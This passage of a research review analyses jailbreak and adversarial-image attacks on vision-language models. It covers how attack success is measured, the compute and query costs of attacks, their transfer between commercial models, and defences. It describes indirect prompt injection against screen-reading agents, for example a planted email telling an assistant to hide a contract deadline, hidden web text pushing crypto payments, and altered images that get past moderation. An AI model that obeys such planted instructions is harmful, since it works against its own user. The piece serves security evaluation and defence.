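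The formula assumes that all requests are equally difficult. If one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, the success rate is 10% however often the attacker tries. Real attacks are usually somewhere in between. For example, FORCE's success rate on LLaVA-1.6 rose from 26% to 69%, well below the near-100% that 100 independent tries would have given. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires results for each request, which papers often leave out.

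Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that ignored this difference. The reported success rates were 89% for a new text jailbreak and 31% for GCG, but the new method had 392 tries per request, while GCG had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

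They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2 fifty times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about fifty tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. A developer who tests an attack with many tries should therefore compare it with a plain request repeated just as often.

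The same problem affects image attacks. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming (testing a model by attacking it), notes that Gong and colleagues sampled several answers to each request when they measured FigStep. If they counted a request as a success when any one of those answers succeeded, their 2023 average of 82.5% is not comparable with the single-try rates that Chen and colleagues found in 2026. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent tries. FigStep's success rate has probably fallen since 2023, but by less than these figures suggest.

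### Judges that disagree

Chen and colleagues scored some answers again with a second automatic judge. The two judges' success rates for FigStep on Gemma differed by 2 to 18 percentage points, depending on the version of the image. Changing the judge can therefore change the measured effect of an image as well as the overall rate. In the test that swapped scenes on Qwen, the success rate dropped under both judges, by 20.8 points under the second.

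A person also checked 250 answers, many chosen because they were borderline, and agreed with the main judge on 80%. The two would have agreed on about half by chance.

Automatic judges can do much worse than this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from attacks on four open text models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four automatic judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Another automatic judge had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, so few were obvious refusals. Judges would do better on a typical set of answers, but they are most needed for the doubtful ones.

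These errors can change which attack looks best. The Best-of-N attack makes thousands of slightly different attempts, which gives a judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

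Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is:

reported ASR = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally vulnerable.

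Filters outside the model cause a similar problem. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the attack's success rate against Claude was 0% because the service blocked all 313 requests before returning an answer. In two other tests, the service blocked 4.2% of requests with unrelated photographs and 41.5% of those with related scenes. If blocked requests count as failures, the unrelated photographs had the higher success rate, at 31.6% against 22.0%. If blocked requests are left out, the related scenes did better, at 37.7% against 33.0%. Counting the blocked requests measures the whole service, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring the model, but only on the requests that the filter let through.

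### Comparing rates from different papers

The requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks. Models had "failed" on 31% to 52% of these requests without any attack. One of the supposedly forbidden requests asked about the subscription models of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules and that answering two clearly would not. They considered the other seven borderline.

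They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates have to estimate comparable quantities, so the success rate for one try can't be compared with the rate for the best of 392 tries. The requests and the judge also have to measure those quantities accurately. Their analysis and the audit by Schwinn and colleagues both concern text models, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

Shared benchmarks remove some of the differences between papers. One is MMJ-Bench (Weng et al., 2025), which Wang and colleagues describe as a unified framework for comparing image jailbreaks and defences. But Chen and colleagues point out that an overall score on such a benchmark doesn't show which property of an image caused a failure.

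Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely when studies use different tests. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, FigStep succeeded 1% of the time in the study by Chen and colleagues, attacks in MMJailBench succeeded 9.0% of the time on average, and the typed jailbreaks that Balakrishnan and colleagues used succeeded 46.6% of the time. These figures are compatible because each study asked the model for different things in different ways.

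Comparisons within one paper are safer, but they can still depend on how the researchers count successes. For example, FC-Attack's flowcharts beat optimised noise on GPT-4o only when an attack counted as successful if any of three layouts worked.

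## What each kind of attack costs

Ye and colleagues claim that capability-based attacks save resources, which can be checked against figures from other papers. These papers cover four ways to attack a VLM: computing gradients on the target, computing them on surrogate models, querying the target repeatedly, and sending it a fixed image that needs no search. Besides computation, an attack takes work to design, and every query gives the provider a chance to notice the attacker.

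### Computing gradients

*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) measures the time and memory that Qi and colleagues' white-box jailbreak needs on three open models. The tests ran on one A100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Computing one image took three hours for InstructBLIP, six for LLaVA and nine for MiniGPT-4, and used between 32 and 62 gigabytes of memory. The image is reusable, so an attacker needs to compute it only once for each model.

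Much of the computation goes into the language model, which an attacker can sometimes skip. *VEAttack* computes gradients through the vision encoder alone. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took about 50 minutes to attack each of two sets of photographs. Including the language model raised the time to just over three hours and made the attack slightly stronger on one set and slightly weaker on the other.

*VEAttack* also argues that attacking the whole model takes more work as the number of tasks grows, because each task, such as captioning, requires its own correct answers. An attack on the encoder doesn't need those answers, and it damages every task that relies on the encoder's output. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also reports that attacking the encoder is faster. On LLaVA-1.5, a perturbation that works on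 many images took 3.19 hours to compute through the encoder and 20.42 hours through the full model.

Gradient attacks can therefore require much less computation than the survey suggests, if the attacker knows which encoder the target uses. *VEAttack* is also untargeted, which makes its goal easier to achieve.

Surrogate attacks compute gradients too, but only on models that are small enough for ordinary hardware. The attacker doesn't have to query the target while preparing the image. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, used one RTX A6000, a workstation card. *One Attack to Fool Them All* gives times per image on one RTX 4090, a card sold mainly for gaming. Dividing these times by the success rates gives the computing time per success:

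| Attack | Time per image | Success, six commercial models | Time per success | Time per success, GPT-5.4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCAttack | 79 s | 69.7% | 113 s | 182 s |
| O-Attack, 3 random crops per step | 86 s | 71.7% | 120 s | 139 s |
| O-Attack, 10 random crops per step | 245 s | 81.4% | 301 s | 317 s |
| M-Attack-V2 | 283 s | 69.2% | 409 s | 609 s |
| FOA-Attack | 284 s | 46.2% | 615 s | 811 s |

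The long version of O-Attack succeeds most often, but it takes about two and a half times as long per success as the short version. An attacker who can tolerate some failures would do better with the short version, while one who gets a single chance would choose the long one. Both are cheap to run. Assuming the card rents for a dollar an hour, even the slowest attack costs about eight cents per image.

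Low compute requirements don't help if the attack fails to transfer. *Chain of Attack* (COA) nearly always failed in O-Attack's tests, and in its own tests it got LLaVA to give the attacker's chosen description only 12% to 15% of the time.

### Estimating a gradient from the outputs

An attacker who can't compute a gradient on the target can estimate one from its outputs. Guan and colleagues do this with a method called ZO-SPSA. It changes all the pixels slightly in a random pattern and measures the effect, then applies the reverse pattern and measures again. With x for the image, Δ for the pattern, h for a small step and f for how close the model is to the attacker's chosen answer:

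slope along Δ = ( f(x + hΔ) − f(x − hΔ) ) / 2h

If the slope is positive, the attacker moves the pixels along the pattern. If it is negative, the attacker moves them the opposite way.

The toy model from the section on gradients has a score of 0.2 × (pixel 1) − 0.3 × (pixel 2) + 0.1 × (pixel 3), and the attacker wants to raise it. Suppose the random pattern is (+1, +1, −1). The slope along this pattern is 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.2, so the attacker reverses it, lowering pixels 1 and 2 and raising pixel 3. This moves pixel 1 in the wrong direction. Changing each pixel by 4 brightness levels raises the score by 0.8, compared with 2.4 for a step of the same size that follows the true gradient.

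A single random pattern helps less as the number of pixels grows. If all n pixel values matter equally, one pattern achieves on average about √(2/(πn)) of the progress that the true gradient would. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the fraction is about 1/500. *Zer0-Jack* (2024), which estimates the gradient in a similar way, warns that performance can be very poor on high-resolution images and divides them into patches to reduce the problem.

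In practice, the penalty was smaller for ZO-SPSA, which used 50,000 forward passes (runs of the model without the backward calculation), compared with 5,000 steps for the white-box attack.

| Model | White-box time | White-box memory | ZO-SPSA time | ZO-SPSA memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9 h | 32 GB | 55 h | 16 GB |
| LLaVA | 6 h | 62 GB | 48 h | 30 GB |
| InstructBLIP | 3 h | 38 GB | 22 h | 29 GB |

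ZO-SPSA saves memory by avoiding the backward pass, but it takes six to eight times as long. (For MiniGPT-4, the paper's text gives 5 hours and its table gives 55, which fits the other results better.) On harmful requests from AdvBench, its images succeeded between 60% and 83% of the time. More queries did not reliably help. In one set of tests, the share of toxic answers was 54.0% after 10,000 steps and 36.0% after 30,000.

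Guan and colleagues also report that their images transfer well. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 led LLaVA to produce toxic text for 61.5% of prompts, compared with 9.2% without an attack. However, LLaVA's rate was almost exactly the same whichever of the three models the image was computed on. The rates without an attack match to the decimal those that Qi and colleagues published in 2023, so Guan and colleagues may have reused those figures. If their test set-up differed from the earlier one, the difference could account for some of the increase.

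ZO-SPSA is also hard to use against a commercial assistant. It needs the probability of a sentence the attacker chose, even if the model would refuse to write it. *Zer0-Jack* notes that many commercial models give users output probabilities, but a service may return them only for the words the model writes. Guan and colleagues ran all their tests on open models, where nobody limits the number of queries. At one query per second, 50,000 queries to a commercial service would take about 14 hours.

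Some attacks need only the model's written answer. *Spatial-Spectral Homogeneous Attacks on Physical-World Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Chen and Hu, 2026) describes a small patch that an attacker can print and place in a scene. The method makes random changes to the patch, checks whether each one moves the model's answer close enough to a chosen sentence, and averages the changes according to the results. With up to 10,000 queries, it made LLaVA-1.5 answer exactly "I don't know" in 87.5% of tests on one set of digital images. The rate was 75.7% when the patches were printed and photographed.

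Liu, Chen and Hu report that their attack took 7 minutes of computing time and 20 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5 to 29 minutes and 22 to 35 gigabytes for three other attacks. They don't name the graphics card. If the 7 minutes cover all 10,000 queries, the model answered about 24 per second, whereas ZO-SPSA ran less than one forward pass per second. The two papers' timings may cover different things.

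### Using one model to attack another

Query-based attacks need far fewer queries when they search over meaningful content instead of pixel values. In automated red teaming, one model generates inputs, sends them to the target and uses the replies to improve its next attempts.

*IDEATOR* (2024) uses MiniGPT-4 as the attacker, together with an image generator. For each harmful request, it starts up to seven separate attacks and revises each up to twice, for at most 21 queries. It succeeded on 94% of 100 requests against another copy of MiniGPT-4, averaging 5.34 queries per success. The target complied with 35% of the requests without any attack. The experiments ran on a single A100, and the attacking model needed no further training.

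Most of the improvement seems to come from making more attempts rather than from learning from the replies. One attempt succeeded on 45% of requests. Revising it twice raised this to 68%, but three fresh attempts reached 64%. Seven fresh attempts reached 85%, more than the 80% from nine attempts spread across three lines of revision.

*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) found a much larger benefit from feedback. Its method fine-tunes the attacking model during the search, using scores from a judge model, and makes at most 40 attempts per request. It succeeded on 66% of 50 requests against GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same attacking model succeeded on 8% with at least as many attempts.

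An attacker can save the inputs that such a search finds and send them to other models. Liao and colleagues tested this on two open and two commercial models:

| Model used for the search | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 66.0% | – | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 51.0% | 25.0% | – |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.0% | – | 19.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 36.5% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

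Inputs found on the commercial models generally transferred better. Liao and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to break a better-protected model will usually work on a weaker one. But the open models were easier to attack in general. CS-DJ, which sends fixed inputs without any search, scored 53.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 59.5% on InternVL3 in the paper's main test. The inputs found on GPT-4o-mini scored only 6.5 to 9 percentage points higher.

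The search made a bigger difference on GPT-4o, where CS-DJ scored 14.0% and inputs found on InternVL3 scored 32.0%. An attacker can run that search on a private copy of the open model, so OpenAI would see only the finished inputs.

*IDEATOR* also transferred well. Inputs found on MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 82% of requests with LLaVA, 88% with InstructBLIP and 75% with Chameleon. On the same three models, fixed images made with the *MM-SafetyBench* method succeeded on 46%, 29% and 22% of requests, and requests sent without an attack succeeded 7%, 12% and 16% of the time. Chameleon has no connector, so the attack also transferred to a different architecture.

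The same researchers used IDEATOR to search for inputs that worked against GPT-4o-mini, then collected them into a reusable test set. In later tests, these inputs succeeded 72.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 46.3% on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An input that has worked once can therefore fail later, even on the same model.

### Fixed images and human effort

Writing a request in a picture takes almost no computation, and the attacker needs no earlier queries. The survey's claim about saving resources holds best for this kind of attack. Other fixed images take more preparation. CS-DJ uses CLIP to search a large image collection for photographs unrelated to the request. Some flowchart and role-play attacks also needed a specially trained language model or trial runs on LLaVA.

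Human effort is harder to compare because papers rarely report it. Zou, Li and Chen's 70 hand-made flowcharts must have taken far longer than computing 70 images with O-Attack, and someone also had to think of using flowcharts. Once a method is public, though, other attackers can copy it with almost no effort, and this is equally true of O-Attack, whose code is public. Developers can also train their models to resist a published method, and attackers then have to design a new one.

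The table lists the reported costs. Query counts exclude the final use of the finished image, except for fixed images, where that use is the only query.

| Attack | Year of test | Hardware | Computing time | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box jailbreak | 2026 | One A100 | 3–9 h per image | None through a service |
| O-Attack (surrogates) | 2026 | One RTX 4090 | 86–245 s per image | 0 |
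| ZO-SPSA | 2026 | One A100 | 22–55 h per image | 50,000 |
| IDEATOR | 2024 | One A100 | – | 5.34 on average, at most 21 |
| VERA-V | 2026 | A6000 and H100 cards | – | At most 40 |
| Words written in an image | – | Any computer | Negligible | 1 |

These attacks have different goals, so the table can't show which one offers the best value.

### Cost per success

A fairer comparison spreads the set-up cost over everything the attack achieves. With F for the set-up cost, n for the number of tries, c for the cost of each try and p for the success rate:

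cost per success = ( F + n × c ) / ( n × p )

Suppose the restaurant owner wants AI assistants to recommend the soup and can choose between two altered menu photographs. The first costs $2 to make but works only on one little-used assistant, so it succeeds in 1% of tries. The second costs $200, works on many assistants and succeeds in 50% of tries. Each try costs one cent. All these numbers are invented.

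| Tries | Cheap image, 1% success | Costly image, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3.00 | $4.02 |
| 204 | $1.98 | $1.98 |
| 1,000 | $1.20 | $0.42 |
| 10,000 | $1.02 | $0.06 |

The more expensive image becomes the better choice after about 204 tries. As the number of tries grows, the set-up cost matters less and the cost per success approaches c/p, which is $1.00 for the first image and $0.02 for the second. Transfer is therefore worth most to an attacker who expects to reach many models, and worth nothing to one who wants a single answer from one particular model.

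An attack that needs few queries per success can still fail on most requests. On GPT-4o, CS-DJ succeeded on 14.0% of requests, which works out to about seven queries per success. VERA-V succeeded on 67.75% with up to 40 queries per request, or at most 59 queries per success. CS-DJ may therefore need fewer queries per success, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs an answer to one of the requests it failed on.

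Providers can make attacks harder by limiting how fast an account sends queries, logging suspicious queries and closing the account. These controls are a serious obstacle for a method that needs 10,000 queries, but much less so for IDEATOR, which usually needs about five. An attacker can also avoid them by developing the input on an open model and sending only the finished version. The restaurant owner never has to query the assistant, because customers upload the menu from their own accounts.

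## Why transfer matters for systems in use

Outsiders can't download the weights of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, but transfer removes much of the protection this gives the people who use those products. If a hostile image worked only on the model used to compute it, the danger would fall mainly on products built from open models. The amount of harm depends on what the attack makes a model do and on what the product does with the model's answer.

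### One image, many readers

Someone who puts an image on a web page or a wall usually can't tell which model will read it. Suppose travellers photograph the restaurant owner's menu with several different assistants. If assistant i has a share sᵢ of the travellers, and the menu's hidden instruction works on it with probability pᵢ, the share of travellers affected is:

reach = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ

Suppose four assistants have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the travellers as users. An image that works 80% of the time on the most popular assistant and never on the others reaches 32% of the travellers. An image that works half the time on all four reaches 50%, and the owner doesn't need to know which assistant each traveller uses.

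O-Attack computes its misdescription images on open encoders, and many of these images fool several models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, the attack failed on 22.8% of pictures with GPT-5.4, 18.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19.1% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These rates add up to 60.3%, so even if every failure was on a different picture, at least 39.7% of the pictures must have fooled all three models. If the failures were independent, the figure would be about 51%.

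Switching suppliers would not protect a customer much. O-Attack's success rate across the ten commercial models in that paper ranged from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3.

Providers also replace their models often. Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), with version 5.1 in between. An image tailored to one model may therefore be useful for only two or three months, since jailbreak images lose much of their effect even between checkpoints of the same model. An attack that transfers can keep working after the model it was made on is replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes attacks on browsing assistants that testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7. With the product's safeguards turned off, these attacks also worked on newer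 models, succeeding 2.64% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 6.04% on Fable 5.

Older models can also stay in service behind newer ones, which leaves customers who have moved to the new model partly exposed to attacks on the old one. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly related to cyberattacks, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. This happened in 11% of the browser attempts, and those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of them succeeded, compared with under 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter doesn't pick requests at random, so this gap may overstate the difference between the models.

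### Content moderation

A platform may use a VLM to check whether uploaded images show something forbidden. To get such an image past the check, an attacker only needs to make the model describe it as something harmless, which requires neither a jailbreak nor an exact output sentence. People who see the post will still recognise what the image shows.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* tested this on labelled images from UnsafeBench in four categories: illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. The researchers altered unsafe images with O-Attack and asked two commercial models whether each image belonged to the category.

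| Model | Unsafe images detected, originals | Unsafe images detected, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

The models often justified their verdicts by describing an innocent scene. They described violent images as people walking near a wall, or as a decorated kitchen.

A second model from another company can make up for the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones, and a transferable attack causes both models to make the same mistake. If a platform blocked every image that either model flagged, it would catch at least 76.3% of the original images, because GPT-5.5 alone catches that many. It would catch at most 10.1% of the altered images, even if the two models never flagged the same one.

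This is a laboratory result, and the researchers tested general-purpose assistants rather than a platform's whole moderation system. A real platform may also compare uploads with known forbidden images, run specialised classifiers and act on users' complaints. Both models missed between a quarter and a third of the unaltered images, so a platform that relied on either model alone would have let many through even without an attacker.

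### Assistants that read the screen

Some assistants act for the user by opening web pages, clicking buttons and sending messages. Many of them receive the screen as screenshots, so any text a stranger can put on the screen reaches the model as part of an image.

*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents on 306 cases in which web pages displayed instructions meant for the agent. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that operate a whole computer and up to 100% against agents that operate a browser. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the attacker has less control and can fill only one bounded area of an otherwise trustworthy page, as an advertiser might.

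The largest test of transfer between agents was a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by planting instructions in material the models would read, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved operating a computer through screenshots, with the instructions placed in sidebars, advertisements and similar places. In those eight, 3.13% of attempts succeeded overall, and 16.2% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

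Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models:

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5, Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

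Attacks that got past the best-defended model usually worked on other models too, while attacks on an easy target often worked only on other easy targets. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the more transferable attacks exploit something basic in how models learn to follow instructions. The evidence is limited because only 44 attacks in the rerun came from Opus 4.5, contestants could adapt a method from one model to the next, and most of the scenarios used text rather than images.

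Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, has since built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that transferred well. In results Anthropic published in September 2026, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Against most other companies' models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it operated a computer through the screen, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. Shared weaknesses therefore persist across suppliers, although some suppliers have reduced them far more than others.

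Anthropic also publishes rates from its own tests. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, come from VentureBeat's account of that model's system card, and the rest come from the system card for Fable 5.1. The attacker had 200 tries at each computer-use scenario and 10 at each browser scenario.

| Agent and model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no added safeguards | The same, with safeguards |
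|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Computer use, Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Browser, Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 16.4% | 0.9% |
| Browser, Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 9.1% | 0% |

The drop since February is large, but the rates also depend on how good the attacker is. In coding tests against Fable 5.1, a weaker version of Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts and a stronger one on 56.87%. Every success of the stronger version came from requests that Opus 4.8 had answered. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of an earlier test, while the newer attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time with safeguards off.

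Attacks can also be very effective in a few scenarios even when the average success rate is low. Fable 5.1's 2.64% attack success rate in the browser comes from 29 successes, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. Attacks in those ten worked 29% of the time. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, putting every agent that summarises it at risk. If the email resembles one of the ten scenarios, the attacker should expect far more than the 26 successes that a 2.64% rate would give.

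These tests favour the attacker in other ways. The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the automated attacker was tested on the same scenarios it trained on. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Real attackers therefore need transferable attacks more than the attackers in these tests did.

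Security researchers have also demonstrated working attacks outside the developers' own tests. Sood (2026), in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, describes a harmless-looking image file that could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports on InkJect, a demonstration by the company DeepKeep in which a picture that looks blank to a person could make a model create an extra administrator account. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that the company LayerX got past the guardrails of competing AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. These cases show that products people use have this weakness, but the attackers were researchers.

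Criminals have tried at least the version of this attack that puts instructions in a web page's text instead of an image. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Finding these websites doesn't establish that any agent paid.

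### Cameras in the physical world

An attacker who wants to fool a car's or robot's camera can only place an object in the scene. The attacker can't adjust every pixel or control the distance, angle or light.

Liu and colleagues designed their printable patches for these conditions. They started from pictures of ordinary objects, matched each patch's texture to its surroundings, and simulated changes in lighting, camera position and patch shape. On digital images, the patches made four open VLMs give exactly the chosen answer in 84.5% to 90.1% of tests. The rate was somewhat lower for photographs of printed patches, as described in the section on costs.

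The method adjusts each patch by querying the target model thousands of times, so its success doesn't show that one patch works on several models. This matters for cars because an attacker can't send thousands of trial images to a passing vehicle's camera. The attacker would have to develop the patch on another model and rely on transfer, or obtain the same system and experiment on it in private.

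An attack that uses words on a sign is more likely to transfer, as the 2024 study of typographic attacks on driving systems argued. In the SCAM tests, real handwriting worked about as well as digital text. Passers-by can also read the sign, but they may not recognize a misleading word on a poster or a van as an attack. One such sign could affect every make of car that passes it.

This evidence comes from laboratory tests, several of them on older open models, not from accidents or attacks on public roads. It also does not show how a complete vehicle would react, because a car may combine a camera with radar, maps and fixed rules.

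### What the system is allowed to do

O-Attack's high success rates measure how often models misdescribed its images. The same share of images wouldn't necessarily get a commercial model to give dangerous instructions. Jailbreak images have transferred less reliably, and Zhang and colleagues' method, which had the highest rates on commercial models, also learned from the target's replies.

Making a model misdescribe an image doesn't give the attacker control of an agent either. O-Attack only has to convey roughly the right subject, but an attacker who wants an agent to pay a particular account has to convey the exact account number. Bailey and colleagues' images that made a model output an exact sentence did not transfer. The attacks that worked on many suppliers' agents in the contest used readable instructions. Moderation is more exposed to pixel noise because what happens to an image depends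 directly on the model's description of it.

How much harm a successful attack does depends on the agent's permissions. If the traveller's assistant can only answer questions, the worst outcome is a disappointing meal. If it can also book tables and pay deposits, the hidden instruction on the menu could cost the traveller money. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

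An agent with ordinary access to an inbox can do damage, even without access to a bank account. In one of the contest's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant follows them, the user may not find out about the deadline until it has passed.

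For camera inputs, too, the harm depends on what the VLM is used for. A misleading sign can make a VLM describe the street incorrectly to a passenger, but it could cause a collision if the VLM decides when to brake.

### Do open weights help attackers or defenders?

O-Attack gets the gradients it needs from three CLIP encoders that anyone can download. Without open models, the attacker would have to estimate gradients from the target's replies, which can take tens of thousands of queries and would give the provider many chances to notice. By this argument, a company that publishes its weights also makes other companies' products easier to attack.

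But defenders can use the same open models to find shared weaknesses before attackers do. Public weights let Schaeffer and colleagues compare more than 40 VLMs, and let Gupta and colleagues measure how their internal representations align. Open models also make it easier to share examples of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but on no closed model, so publication put the closed products at little extra risk. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes for AI security.

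The contest results weaken both arguments for written instructions. None of the rerun attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker who practised only on Qwen would have learned little about beating Opus. A defender who tested only Qwen would also have missed the attacks that mattered most for Opus. The attacks that transferred best came from a closed model, which contestants accessed through ordinary use. However, contestants wrote their attacks by hand without using Qwen's weights, so the contest doesn't test open models as a source of gradients.

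Open encoders are well documented to help attackers make misdescription images, but restricting new releases would do little to prevent this. OpenAI published CLIP's weights in 2021, and people who have copies can keep using them. Releasing another encoder of the same kind would also give attackers little more help, since O-Attack gained almost nothing from a fourth one. New open VLMs could matter more for jailbreaks, because Zhang and colleagues computed their images on a complete model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a newer open model might resemble the commercial ones more closely.

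## Defences, and what white-box testing is still for

Ye and colleagues predict a shift to black-box attacks and add that prompt-based defences, meaning safety instructions added to the input, often stop them. Defenders can also screen an image before the model sees it, check the answer before the user does, or retrain the model. Each approach stops only some attacks and can also block harmless requests or make the model less accurate.

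### Safety instructions in the prompt

AdaShield puts a safety instruction in front of the user's message to trigger refusals the VLM has already learned. One version always uses the same instruction. In the other, a second model writes, tests and improves instructions, and the system picks one to suit each query. Neither version requires retraining the VLM.

The survey cites AdaShield, UniGuard and MLLM-Protector for its statement about prompt-based defences, but only AdaShield works through the prompt alone. UniGuard adds text to the prompt and protective noise to the image. MLLM-Protector does not change the prompt, but uses one language model to detect harmful answers and another to rewrite them.

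In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested these three defences and ten others on GPT-4o against four capability-based attacks: FigStep, HIMRD (which splits a request between image and text), CS-DJ (which uses many small pictures) and MML (which disguises text). An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful, addressed the request and gave a fair amount of detail. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence and with nine of the thirteen.

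| Defence | What it does | FigStep | HIMRD | CS-DJ | MML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.7% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| AdaShield | Adds instructions | 1.3% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 37.9% |
| UniGuard | Adds instructions and image noise | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| ECSO | Replaces the image with a caption | 8.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| CIDER | Removes noise and compares | 9.2% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 55.5% |
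| QGuard | Filters inputs | 2.6% | 1.1% | 18.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Filters inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 21.6% | 55.7% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks answers | 4.6% | 3.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Checks answers | 8.5% | 7.6% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| ShieldLM | Checks answers | 9.1% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 56.3% |

AdaShield lowered the success rate of all four attacks. It stopped almost nine in ten of the FigStep and HIMRD attacks that would otherwise have worked, about six in ten for CS-DJ, and only a third for MML, the strongest attack. The survey's statement is therefore fair for simpler attacks, but more than a third of MML attempts still succeeded, probably because a safety instruction can only help if the model detects that the request is harmful, which a disguise makes harder.

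AdaShield also did poorly on models trained to reason step by step. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested it on one such model, the open R1-Onevision. They used HADES attacks, whose images combine written words, a generated picture and a perturbation. Without a defence, 69.1% of the attacks succeeded. AdaShield lowered this by at most 25.3 percentage points, so at least 43.8% still succeeded.

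### Screening images and checking answers

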